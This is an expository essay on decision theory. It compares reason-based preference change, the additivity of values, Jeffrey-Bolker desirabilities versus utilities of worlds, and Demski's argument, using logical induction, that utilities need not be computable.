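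This also gives people something to discuss when they agree on the facts. Suppose two voters both assign weight 2 to health care being available to everyone and weight 1 to it being cheap for them. If both properties are salient to one voter and only the cost is salient to the other, they will disagree about whether an expensive universal system is better than a cheap limited one. They could settle the disagreement by agreeing on which properties to consider. In standard theory, people who still disagree after sharing all their information can only look for a compromise.

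Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. One could object that he has learned something, such as how easily he could die. Their example of a poor person who becomes rich and stops caring about poverty, without forgetting anything about it, is harder to explain this way. An agent who learns by ruling out possibilities can't get them back, whereas properties can become salient and stop being salient many times. Someone fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects that wine would tempt him once he was inside. He already knows what wine is like, and expects a change in his preferences that he doesn't want.

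Dietrich and List also offer an interpretation on which the agent's fundamental preferences between alternatives as she perceives them never change, but she perceives the alternatives differently in different contexts. This makes the theory close to Schwarz's, since the weighing relation has the same role as the fixed values of concerns. The main difference is that a concern includes everything the agent ultimately cares about, while Dietrich and List's agent may overlook some of it. Whether a change in salience is a real change in what she wants or just an oversight seems to depend on whether she would still endorse her choice after considering everything.

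### Which properties are selected

Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property salient, or "selected", as he puts it. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theory on which the colour of the cup is the only selected property would predict her choice as well as one on which taste is. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define selected properties as the agent's reasons for her preferences, but then they couldn't use selected properties to explain what reasons are.

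Observing more of her choices would help us tell whether taste or colour matters to her. If it is colour, she should prefer tea in a red cup to coffee in a blue one. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, point out that we can predict choices in new contexts by recombining properties in new ways. But this test assumes that the same properties stay salient when we swap the cups, and the theory allows the salient properties to change.

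We therefore need a separate hypothesis about salience. Even a modest one has consequences. If at most three properties can be salient at once, an alternative can have only 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so no ranking can have more than eight levels. Dietrich and List mention accounts of salience based on attention, emotional response, awareness and understanding what something is like, but leave it to psychologists to decide between them. Schwarz is right that the formal theory has no account of its own. Until psychologists supply one, the theory describes how salience would affect preferences but doesn't identify anyone's salient properties.

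### Rain as a reason

The person with the umbrella will probably say she is carrying it because it is raining. Yet she doesn't care about rain for its own sake, and it will rain whether or not she carries an umbrella. Described in enough detail, her options are to carry the umbrella in the rain and stay dry with her hands full, or to leave it at home and get wet with her hands free. Both options include rain, so rain isn't what makes the first one better.

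Schwarz concludes that we use the word "reason" for two different things. When an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, staying dry is a reason because she ultimately cares about it, while rain is a reason because it suggests that carrying the umbrella will get her what she cares about. Dietrich and List's theory models only reasons like staying dry.

Schwarz's *Sher on the weight of reasons* discusses Itai Sher's proposal to measure reasons like rain by how much learning a fact would change an act's desirability. With a 0.3 chance of rain, carrying the umbrella is worth 8 to the agent and going without it is worth 7. If she learns that it is raining, carrying it is still worth 8 but going without it is worth 0, so the advantage of carrying it rises from 1 to 8. Once we know how much she values the things she cares about, we can therefore calculate how much rain matters to her decision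 without listing rain among those things.

### Framing effects and menus

Dietrich and List want their theory to explain framing effects, in which people's preferences depend on how we describe the options. For example, someone may prefer yogurt labeled "95% fat-free" to the same yogurt labeled "5% fat". One possible explanation is that the labels make different properties salient. But the two descriptions are true in exactly the same worlds, so in Jeffrey's theory they express the same proposition and must have the same desirability.

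Dietrich and List allow two properties to differ in description even if the same alternatives have them. Schwarz replies that an outcome may then no longer determine a list of properties, even if we know which properties are selected. Explaining framing effects this way would also mean giving up the assumption that logically equivalent propositions are equally desirable. This is a serious drawback, because the proof that Jeffrey's calculations don't depend on how we divide a proposition relied on that assumption.

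Some preferences that look just as inconsistent don't require such changes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but if there is also a large slice, he takes the medium one. This would make no sense if he cared only about how much cake he gets, but it does if he wants a big slice and also doesn't want to take the biggest one on the plate. He can have both desires all along, so we don't need to assume that different properties are salient in the two cases.

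### Whether the values of features add up

In the umbrella table, being dry adds 10 whether or not her hands are free, and having her hands free adds 2 whether or not she is dry. An agent with ten independent all-or-nothing basic desires has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 concerns, but if values always add up like this, we need only 11 numbers to calculate the values of them all. One is the value of the concern in which she gets nothing she wants, and the other ten are the amounts that satisfying each desire adds.

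These numbers differ from desirabilities. A tenant might be sorry to learn that she will live in a flat of 200 square metres, because it is probably expensive or far from the centre, but still think the space is good in itself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore assigns the flat's size a subvalue, which measures how much the size contributes if the location and cost stay the same.

We also have to avoid counting the same advantage twice. Suppose a central flat gets +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, and a suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1. The totals are −2 and 0, so the suburban flat scores higher. If we add two more criteria, a short commute and getting up later, and give the central flat +1 for each and the suburban flat −1 for each, the totals become 0 and −2, and the central flat scores higher. But a short commute and getting up later are part of what makes the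 location good, so we have counted them twice.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, with at least three attributes and some technical conditions, we can represent complete and transitive preferences by adding up subvalues exactly when the preferences are strongly separable. Preferences are strongly separable if, whenever two options share some attributes, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared attributes are. For example, a tenant might prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach if both flats cost £500, but prefer the beach if both cost £400. Her preferences aren't strongly separable, so no sum of subvalues for size, location and cost can represent them.

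Dietrich and List don't generally assume that values add up, because the importance of one property may depend on which others are present. Schwarz does assume this, though he is aware of apparent counterexamples. For example, he likes riding his bike and listening to music, but not both at once. Similarly, Kant is supposed to have thought that happiness is good in virtuous people but not in wicked ones.

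Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, replies that these cases involve further basic desires. He also wants to be able to concentrate on what he is doing, and Kant presumably wanted people to get what they deserve. If somebody wants to be rich and wants to be famous, but doesn't want to be both, we can add "not being both" to the things she cares about. If nothing else works, we can treat the whole combination as a single thing she cares about. Schwarz therefore sees additivity as a constraint on how we should describe values, not as a substantive claim about them.

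*A reason-based theory of rational choice* defends its second axiom in a similar way. Suppose a man prefers McDonald's to an organic restaurant, and neither serves wine. He then starts to care about whether there is Bordeaux with dinner and now prefers the organic restaurant, which seems to violate the axiom. Dietrich and List reply that another property, such as the food being sophisticated, must have become salient at the same time.

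Both replies are plausible in these examples. But if we can always add another desire or property when an assumption fails, we learn little from it about what people are like. Schwarz's desire to concentrate explains why he doesn't listen to music on his bike, whereas a desire not to be both rich and famous only restates the preference we wanted to explain.

Separability between outcomes is also too weak for decision theory. In the example of pain and admiration, being admired always makes things better, and so does avoiding pain. We could represent the ranking of the four combinations by giving 3 points for being admired and 2 for being free from pain. If values added up in this way, any two gambles that each offer an even chance of admiration and an even chance of avoiding pain would be equally good. But on Schwarz's illustrative utilities, an even chance of "no pain, admired" and "pain,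 not admired" is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = 0, while an even chance of "pain, admired" and "no pain, not admired" is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. An additive scale can therefore fit an agent's preferences between outcomes that are certain and still rank gambles incorrectly.

The theorem requires enough outcomes to fill the gaps between values, and a comment on Schwarz's post raises a problem with this condition. If the happiness of people who deserve it always mattered more than the happiness of people who don't, the possible values might form two separate "islands". The commenter suggests that imaginary outcomes could fill the gap, and Schwarz agrees that this may solve the problem.

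### Whether there is a most basic level

Moral philosophers have asked a similar question about what is good in itself, in works such as Gilbert Harman's "Toward a Theory of Intrinsic Value" (1967) and Feldman's *Basic Intrinsic Value* (2000). In decision theory, the question is whether we ever reach propositions that settle everything the agent cares about.

Schwarz notes that we could find an agent's concerns without knowing her basic desires, by grouping all the worlds she considers equally good. But this requires her to rank complete worlds, which Jeffrey and Bolker wanted to avoid. If we use only the propositions in Bolker's algebra, there may be no concerns to find.

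For example, suppose someone cares how severe her pain is, and severity can be any number on a continuous scale. "The severity is between 3 and 4" isn't a concern, because 3.1 is better than 3.9, and any narrower range also includes better and worse possibilities. "The severity is exactly 3.5" would be a concern if pain were all she cared about. But if she spreads her probability smoothly over the scale, this proposition has probability zero, and Bolker's algebra doesn't distinguish it from a contradiction.

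She has a basic desire for less pain, but in Bolker's algebra that desire doesn't give any proposition a value independent of her beliefs. We could add propositions too specific to have a positive probability, and derive the desirability of each range from them. If we don't, her basic desire is a pattern in the desirabilities of the ranges, such as her preference for lower ranges over higher ones, and can't be their source.

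## Whether desirabilities of propositions presuppose utilities of worlds

Someone who wants less pain can rank ranges of severity even if no proposition in Bolker's algebra states an exact severity. On Demski's view, we need not suppose that each exact severity has a value and that the desirability of a range is the average of these values, though it is natural to think so. He argues that in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory a world is just a proposition specific enough to settle everything, and that "we need not assume there are 'worlds' at all."

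A commenter on his post replied that utility functions are "possibly equivalent or more general". The commenter argued that worlds are models we choose, not configurations of quarks, and that two are enough for the button preference: "she presses the button at some time" and "she never does". Demski objected that with so few worlds we wouldn't know how to take expected values for other propositions.

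This objection seems mistaken. Suppose A is "the button is locked away until Friday", and the agent thinks that if A is true, she has a 0.8 chance of ever pressing it. The desirability of A is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The two worlds are her concerns in Schwarz's sense, and other propositions matter to her only because they make one or the other more likely.

Demski conceded that he had only offered a "plausibly-more-useful alternative" to one view that includes utility functions, but he insisted that utility functions are not more general. If we have probabilities and utilities for worlds, we can define the desirability of a proposition as the expected utility given that it is true, and Jeffrey's rule follows. Bolker's axioms also require an atomless algebra, but Demski pointed out that Zoltan Domotor had generalized them considerably. The commenter accepted this. Demski had heard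 that one can also use ultrafilters to get from desirabilities to a utility function on worlds, but he hadn't found the construction.

### Rebuilding worlds from propositions

The first half of the construction comes from Marshall Stone, who proved in 1936 that we can represent any Boolean algebra as a collection of sets. We define a world as a maximal consistent set of the agent's propositions, which is the same thing as an ultrafilter. Such a set, *w*, meets three conditions:

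- For every proposition A, *w* contains either A or "not A", but not both.
- If *w* contains A and B, it contains "A and B".
- If *w* contains A, and A entails B, it contains B.

We then represent each proposition A by the set [A] of all worlds that contain it. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" work as they do in Broome's model.

We also have to check that different propositions get different sets. If A and B are not equivalent, at least one of "A and not B" and "B and not A" is possible, say "A and not B". If we can extend it to a maximal consistent set, that set is a world in [A] but not in [B]. When the propositions can be listed, we can do this by going through the list, adding each proposition if it is consistent with what we have so far and its negation if it isn't. Bolker's algebra has too many propositions to list, so we need a weak form of the axiom of choice. This guarantees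 that the worlds exist but gives no method for constructing one, which is why Demski called the conversion non-constructive.

In the swim example, the construction reproduces the four rows of the table. Each maximal consistent set contains every proposition that one of the atoms entails.

An atomless algebra has no atoms, or most specific possible propositions, to serve as worlds. Another commenter suggested using the atoms of the algebra's completion, which adds any missing infinite disjunctions, but in the usual sense of "completion" there are none. Every possible element of the completion is entailed by a possible proposition from the original algebra, and that proposition can always be made more specific. Bolker's algebra, for example, is already complete and has no atoms. We therefore have to look for worlds outside the algebra, among sets of propositions.

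The worlds in Broome's algebra of sets of numbers between 0 and 1 are strange. The logician Dana Scott, in *A question about modal models*, calls this algebra "pointless". Since differences of probability zero don't count, "The number is below 0.5 or above 0.5" is the same proposition as T. Every world therefore contains either "below 0.5" or "above 0.5", and the number isn't exactly 0.5 in any world.

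The propositions in such a world can't all be true together, though any finite number of them can. We can divide T into 2, 4, 8 and so on equally probable parts, and each world contains one part from every division. The conjunction of these parts has probability zero, so in Bolker's algebra it is a contradiction. It is therefore doubtful that these worlds are complete ways things could be.

### Recovering a utility for each point

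The second half of the construction assigns utilities to worlds. In what Bolker calls the canonical example, propositions are sets of points, and each point *s* has a utility *u*(*s*). V(A) is the integral of *u* over A, weighted by probability, so the desirability of A is the average of *u* over A.

Bolker notes that we can also go backwards, because *u* is the Radon–Nikodym derivative of V with respect to P. The Radon–Nikodym theorem states that if V and P both add up over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions, and V is zero wherever P is zero, there is a function *u* such that

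V(A) = ∫ *u* dP over A, for every A.

Bolker's conditions guarantee that V and P meet these requirements. If the agent's propositions aren't already sets, we can use Stone's worlds as the points.

The function *u* is called a density by analogy with the density of a material. If we know the mass and volume of every piece of a metal bar, we can work out the density at each point by taking smaller and smaller pieces around it.

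For example, let *x* be the proportion of tomorrow that will be sunny. Suppose the probability that *x* is in an interval is the interval's length, and *u*(*x*) = *x*. For the interval from *a* to *b*,

V = ∫ *x* d*x* = (*b*² − *a*²) / 2 and P = *b* − *a*,

so the desirability is (*a* + *b*) / 2, the midpoint. "It will be sunny for between 20% and 60% of the day" is worth 0.4. "It will be sunny for less than 20% or more than 60% of the day" is worth (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.6, or about 0.57.

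Now suppose we know only the probabilities and desirabilities of intervals, and want to find the value of *x* = 0.3. We can keep halving the interval that contains it:

| Interval | Desirability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.28125 |
| 0.28125 to 0.3125 | 0.296875 |

The desirabilities approach 0.3. For any density, this method gives the right value at all points except a set of probability zero.

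### What the recovered utility leaves open

If we change *u*(0.3) to a million, the desirability of every proposition stays the same, because *x* = 0.3 has probability zero. The same is true if we change *u* at every rational number at once. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine how good any particular point is.

Her preferences don't require *u*(0.3) to be the limit of the desirabilities of smaller and smaller intervals around 0.3. We could add that requirement, but the limit may not exist. If a day is worth 0 when *x* is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above, intervals just below 0.5 are worth 0, intervals just above it are worth 1, and intervals centred on it are worth 0.5. Stone's worlds avoid this problem, because each world near 0.5 contains either "below 0.5" or "above 0.5", so its value is 0 or 1. In Bolker's algebra, all of Stone's worlds have such limits as long as desirabilities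 are bounded.

The recovered utilities also depend on which of the possible scales we start from. The preferences in the sunshine example fit equally well with a probability density of *x* + 0.5 and a utility of *x* / (*x* + 0.5). On the original scale, a half-sunny day is halfway between a sunless day and a fully sunny one. On the new scale, a sunless day has utility 0, a half-sunny day 0.5 and a fully sunny day 2/3, so the half-sunny day is three quarters of the way from the sunless day to the fully sunny one.

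This matters for Broome's problem, in which a government wants to combine people's wants with its own probabilities. Suppose the organizer of a picnic has to choose between two dates for a guest with these preferences. The organizer forecasts that the first date will be about half sunny and that the second is equally likely to be almost entirely sunny or almost entirely sunless. Both dates are worth about 0.5 to the guest on the original scale, but on the new scale the first is worth about 0.5 and the second about 1/3. The guest's preferences among propositions don't determine which scale the organizer should use.

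Finally, the points are made from the agent's own concepts. The point *x* = 0.3 specifies only how much of the day will be sunny. If every proposition she can entertain is true or false in each physical history of the universe, then each history belongs to exactly one of Stone's worlds, and we can give it that world's utility. This would be a utility function of physical states, as in Demski's second tenet. But it requires the physical facts to determine whether a swim is refreshing, which Stone's theorem does not show. Demski agreed with his critic that worlds are more plausible as something the agent imagines than as arrangements of quarks.

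### Preferences that only one framework allows

In her review, Kosoy describes a desirability as corresponding to the conditional expectation of a utility function, but says that no such function need exist. One always exists under Bolker's conditions, but may not if we keep Jeffrey's rule and drop some of those conditions.

Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads. "The first heads is on toss *n*" has probability 1/2ⁿ and desirability 2ⁿ. The agent considers only propositions that allow finitely many values of *n* and propositions that rule out finitely many. We can consistently give the tautology T desirability 0. "The first toss lands heads" has probability ½ and desirability 2, so by Jeffrey's rule "the first toss lands tails" must have desirability −2. We can assign desirabilities to all the other propositions in the same way without breaking the rule.

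No utility function on worlds gives these results. The utility of each outcome would have to be 2ⁿ, so the expected utility of tossing the coin would be infinite, not 0. Desirabilities of propositions can therefore represent a preference that utilities of worlds can't. It is hard to see this as an advantage, because the agent values the news that the first toss lands tails at −2, even though every outcome still possible is worth at least 4. Bolker's continuity condition rules out such preferences.

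Demski mentions a less obviously irrational case. He argues that treating utility as a function of worlds requires probabilities that add up over infinite sequences, and that an agent can't enforce this by checking finitely many of her beliefs. He says that Jeffrey and Bolker don't require such probabilities, which is true of Jeffrey's rule but not of Bolker's theorem.

Even without this requirement, worlds can represent more than Demski suggests. Suppose the agent gives "I will press the button at some time" a probability of 0.5, but her probabilities for pressing it first on day 1, day 2 and so on add up to only 0.3. Stone's worlds include one in which she presses the button at some time but not on any particular day, and we can give it the remaining 0.2. In the earlier encoding, this world is a 1 followed by 0s forever. So worlds can represent her beliefs, but only if we include some that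 couldn't really happen.

There are also preferences that we can represent with worlds but not with Bolker's propositions. Someone may think a day that is sunny exactly 30% of the time would be perfect, and would choose it over any other if she could have it for certain. A theory that allows lotteries over worlds can represent this preference. In Bolker's theory, the proposition that the day is sunny exactly 30% of the time has probability zero, so it has no place in her ranking.

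The commenter who proposed using the completion thought the important difference was which probability distributions the theories compare, rather than whether they include worlds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory compares any two probability distributions over outcomes, while Jeffrey and Bolker's compares only those the agent would have after learning that some proposition was true. This seems right as an explanation of how loosely preferences fix probabilities. In Samet and Schmeidler's example, the ranking already included all three outcomes, so adding worlds wouldn't have helped to fix the probabilities, but adding gambles would have.

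A decision theory without worlds might differ more from one with worlds if its propositions didn't form a Boolean algebra. The propositions of quantum mechanics, which first led Bolker to study averaging, correspond to subspaces of a Hilbert space and don't obey the usual laws for "and" and "or". The averaging condition still makes sense there, but Stone's theorem doesn't apply. If the space has at least three dimensions, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that the propositions can't all be consistently marked true or false, so there are no ordinary worlds to rebuild. Bolker has asked whether anything useful would come of such a decision theory.

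### Which comes first

Under Bolker's conditions, both sides can represent the agent's preferences, but they can still disagree about whether propositions are good because of the worlds in which they are true.

Broome allows that complete worlds may have values of their own, even though atomlessness keeps them out of the ranking. If they do, we can easily explain why desirabilities behave like averages. Otherwise, Jeffrey's rule is a consistency requirement that needs some other justification.

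Assigning utilities to worlds also makes changes in belief simple to describe, because the utilities stay the same while the probabilities change. Suppose a new forecast makes sunny days more likely, so that the probability density changes to 2*x*. With *u*(*x*) = *x* unchanged, the expected value of tomorrow rises from 0.5 to ∫ *x* × 2*x* d*x* = 2/3.

But we can get nearly the same answer using only propositions. If we divide the scale into ten equal intervals, keep their old desirabilities and use their new probabilities, we get 0.665. Smaller intervals bring us as close to 2/3 as we like. The values of points are convenient for this calculation, but we don't need them.

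Demski argues for starting with propositions because agents never finish imagining a world. They can always add another fact, and he thinks even "there is nothing else" is one more proposition. This is plausible about imagination, but it doesn't show that the propositions an agent has now form an atomless algebra. If she has only finitely many, the algebra must have atoms, as in the swim example. Demski observes that Jeffrey doesn't seem committed to atomlessness. Without atomlessness, worlds can be the most specific propositions that the agent ranks.

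*Topological metaphysics* relates the dispute to two approaches to topology, the mathematical study of continuity. It associates possible worlds with point-set topology, which starts with points, and Jeffrey and Bolker with locale theory, which starts with something like verifiable propositions. It also associates locale theory with situation semantics, in which facts are true in particular situations that may leave other matters open. We can rebuild points from verifiable propositions much as Stone did. If the propositions are that *x* is between two rational numbers, we get a point for every real number, although we started with only countably many propositions.

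The real states of affairs may be more detailed than the points we get this way, but *Topological metaphysics* warns that distinctions no observation could reveal may be about things we can't refer to. This is a reason to be suspicious of worlds that go beyond the agent's propositions.

The comparison with Jeffrey and Bolker is loose, however. A precise enough measurement could verify that *x* isn't exactly 0.3, but no measurement could verify that it is. So the negation of a verifiable proposition isn't always verifiable, whereas Jeffrey's theory requires the propositions to be closed under negation. Scott shows that the open sets, which represent the verifiable propositions here, form only part of the algebra that Broome uses.

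Possibility semantics, an approach in logic that replaces worlds with partial possibilities, is a closer match. We can treat each of the agent's propositions, other than the contradiction, as a possibility that settles some matters and leaves others open. The possibility "the picnic is in Alder or Buckeye" makes that disjunction true without making either half of it true. For a complete algebra such as Bolker's, this approach gives back exactly the original propositions. It also handles infinite conjunctions correctly, which Stone's worlds don't, and it doesn't need the axiom of choice. On this interpretation, the guest can assign a desirability of 9 to the possibility "Alder or Buckeye" itself, without first assigning a value to every way the picnic could go.

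## Whether an agent can compute expectations when it cannot compute the utility of a world

If the picnic guest can value "Alder or Buckeye" without valuing every way the picnic could go, perhaps an agent can value an unfinished history without valuing every way it could continue. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses this idea to argue that utilities don't have to be computable. An agent only needs expected utilities for the situations it can be in, and a coherent way to update them as it learns more. These can be computable even if the utility of a complete history is not.

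### Updating the button preference

Demski again uses the button preference, whose uncomputable utility is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if she never does. Suppose she assigns probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ to first pressing the button on day *n*, for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, and probability 1/2 to never pressing it. The probabilities for the separate days add up to 1/2, so her expected utility at the start is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

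After one day without a press, a later press still has a probability of 1/4 on the original scale, and no press at all has 1/2. Her probability of ever pressing is now (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, and her expected utility is ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × (−10) = −3.33. After *n* days without a press, the probability is 1 / (2ⁿ + 1):

| Days without a press | Probability that she ever presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
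| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

These numbers are coherent only if today's value is the average of tomorrow's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. At the start, she has a 1/4 chance of pressing on day 1, which would raise her expected utility to 10, and a 3/4 chance of not pressing, which would lower it to −3.33. The average is 0, which is her expected utility at the start. After one day without a press, her chance of pressing on day 2 is (1/8) / (3/4) = 1/6, so her expected utility is 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × (−6) = −3.33. This calculation applies Jeffrey's rule to "she presses tomorrow" and "she doesn't".

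At no point does she have to find out whether she will ever press the button. If she never does, her expected utility gets closer and closer to −10, which is the utility of her actual history. (In practice, as Demski points out, an agent like this would press the button immediately.)

Demski attacks only the third tenet of reductive utility, by separating the expectations an agent has to compute from the utility function that would justify them. The argument doesn't depend on replacing worlds with propositions. He concedes that one could make the same separation with an ordinary probability measure on histories, and that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't mention computability.

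One reader of Demski's post supported him with the example of a general, who can tell that a manoeuvre improves his side's chances without calculating them. Demski replied that a defender of computable utilities could point to programs like AlphaGo, which learns to evaluate unfinished games of Go from the results of finished ones and so needs a way to score a finished game. An agent that learned its expectations this way would need a computable utility. It couldn't learn the button preference this way, because a history in which nobody presses the button never finishes.

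### A random program

Demski chose very simple probabilities. In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy asks how often the relevant expectations are computable when the utility function isn't, and gives an example in which the expectations aren't computable either. In her example, someone chooses a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on round *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps.

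Every finite stretch of this history has a computable probability. A program can read at most *n* bits in *n* steps, so we can find the probability of a press on round *n* by trying all 2ⁿ sequences of *n* tosses and calculating the fraction that make the program stop at step *n*. For example, if 3 of the 32 sequences of five tosses make it stop at step 5, the probability of a press on round 5 is 3/32.

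The probability that the program ever stops is Chaitin's constant, Ω, whose value depends on the programming language. The expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10. No program can compute this to arbitrary precision, because we could use such a program to solve the halting problem.

Suppose we knew that Ω was strictly between some number *q* and *q* + 1/2,000. We could run all programs side by side until the ones that had stopped had a total probability of at least *q*. Each ten-bit program has a probability of 1/1,024, so if another ten-bit program later stopped, the total would exceed *q* + 1/2,000, which is impossible. So any ten-bit program that was still running would run forever. With a more precise value of Ω, we could do the same for longer programs.

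We can still approximate Ω from below. Let Ωₙ be the probability that the program stops within *n* steps. We can compute Ωₙ, and the expected utility is at least 20Ωₙ − 10. These lower bounds rise towards the correct value, but no program can tell us, for every required precision, how long we have to wait until they are that close. In Demski's example we do know how long to wait. Presses after day 10 have a total probability of 1/2,048, so the first ten days determine the probability of a press to within 0.0005.

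This matters if the agent has to choose. Suppose she can either take a utility of 0 for certain or let the random program determine her utility. She should choose the program if Ω is greater than ½. If it is, she will find out by running programs for long enough, but if it isn't, she may never find out. With computable expectations, she could at least always find an option whose expected utility was within 0.01 of the best.

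She can't compute Ω, her initial probability of a press. If she knew it, she could update on *n* rounds without a press and compute the probability of a later one, which is (Ω − Ωₙ) / (1 − Ωₙ).

She could start from a convenient number greater than Ω instead. Jeffrey's rule allows this, although Bolker's continuity condition doesn't. Suppose Ω is 0.3 and she starts at 0.5. If nobody presses the button, her probability of an eventual press falls towards (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.29, and her expected utility falls towards −4.29. If she had started at 0.3, they would have fallen towards 0 and −10. Starting at 0.5 makes her expectations computable, and they obey Jeffrey's rule, but however long she waits, she still gives an eventual press a probability of more than a quarter.

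Demski's example proves that expectations can be computable when utilities are not. Kosoy's example doesn't contradict this, but it shows that whether they are depends on the agent's probabilities. If the utility is computable, the agent can always compute its expectation, provided she can compute the probability of every finite beginning of a history. For example, if the first N bits of a history fix its utility to within 0.01, she can find her expected utility to within 0.01 by averaging over the 2ᴺ beginnings of length N.

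This seems a better argument for the third tenet than the one that an agent must be able to use its utility function, because agents do need expectations. But it only shows that computable utilities are convenient. Someone who cares whether the button is ever pressed still cares even if a certain machine makes the odds hard to calculate.

### Beliefs as prices

Demski's preferred position uses logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. Ordinary probability theory can't do this because it assumes the agent has already drawn every logical conclusion. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1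 = 2. The same goes for true claims about what a program will output.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the sentence on a given day is the share's price that day. A slow process proves more and more theorems over time. Traders are algorithms that buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader must compute its strategy for day *n* in time bounded by a polynomial in *n*, and its orders must change continuously with the prices.

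We value a trader's shares on a given day under every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has spent less than $50 before the proof appears. From then on, each of its shares is certainly worth $1, so it gains 50 cents every day and its total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents.

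Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any such process of proof. Because each trader responds continuously to prices, there are always prices at which it neither buys nor sells. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader would make almost no profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the theory as a partial solution to the problem that real reasoners don't know all the consequences of what they believe.

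A share can have value even if nobody ever proves the sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that prices in a market that paid out only on proof would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable, not how likely it is to be true. For example, a press of the button would prove "she presses at some time", but no number of days without one would prove "she never presses". Suppose shares in these two sentences cost 20 cents and 30 cents. A trader who buys ten of each pays $5 for shares that are worth $10 whichever sentence is true. For the market to avoid exploitation, the two prices have to approach a total of $1, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true.

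The theory does use worlds here, as assignments of true or false to sentences. But a trader holds shares in only finitely many sentences at any time, so a program can check every assignment to those sentences.

### Utility as a quantity to estimate

Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that we don't need a utility function in this setting. Utility can be what Garrabrant and colleagues call a logically uncertain variable, a quantity that a formula provably defines but whose value the agent may not know. Their example is the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

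For a quantity X between 0 and 1, they define the expected value with precision *k* as the average price of *k* sentences:

E(X) = [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/*k*) + … + P(X > (*k* − 1)/*k*)] / *k*.

For example, if *k* = 4 and the prices of "X > 0", "X > ¼", "X > ½" and "X > ¾" are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected value is 0.55. The more obvious method, multiplying the price of each interval by its position and adding up the results, could give a total above 1, because an agent that hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value might give several intervals a high price.

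For the button preference, let X be 1 if she ever presses the button and 0 if she never does. Each sentence in the formula is then equivalent to "she presses at some time". If each has a price of 0.3, the expected value of X is 0.3 and her expected utility is 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4. She can calculate this without evaluating a history, but the method requires utilities to have known upper and lower limits.

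Demski left the details open. In reply to a reader, he suggested that traders could buy and sell shares in utility, with any rewards the agent receives going to the shareholders. He thought that even if the shares never paid anything, their price would settle like the price of a collector's item, and the market would still make the agent's expectations more coherent over time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a logical inductor converge, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns many patterns long before anyone can prove them. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each about a 10% chance of being a 7.

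However, these guarantees only concern the long run. If we take a logical inductor and set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day, it is still a logical inductor. So an agent may satisfy the criterion and still have absurd expectations on the day she has to make a decision. Jeffrey's rule, by contrast, has to hold every day, but only an agent who already knows all the logical relations between her propositions can be sure of following it.

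### Waiting forever

A logical inductor can also estimate Chaitin's constant if the theory whose theorems it learns can define the constant. Each day's estimate is computable, and the estimates converge. But the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove imply that the limit is too high.

If a program stops, we can prove that it does by running it, so the inductor's probability that it stops approaches 1. But some programs run forever although the theory can't prove that they do. A logical inductor's limiting probability for a sentence is above zero unless the theory refutes the sentence, so even in the limit it gives some probability to these programs stopping. It therefore overestimates Ω, like the agent who started at 0.5 when the correct number was 0.3.

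This can lead to bad decisions. An agent with the simple button preference presses the button now if she has any doubt that she will press it later. But Demski admits that an agent based on logical induction might procrastinate forever if waiting has some real benefit.

For example, suppose pressing the button is worth 10 once a certain program has stopped, but only 2 before that, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent plans to press it as soon as the program stops. The program runs forever, but her theory can't prove this. The theorems guarantee only that her probability of its stopping will settle somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. If it settles at 0.7, waiting always seems to be worth about 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is better than 2, so she waits forever and ends up with −10.

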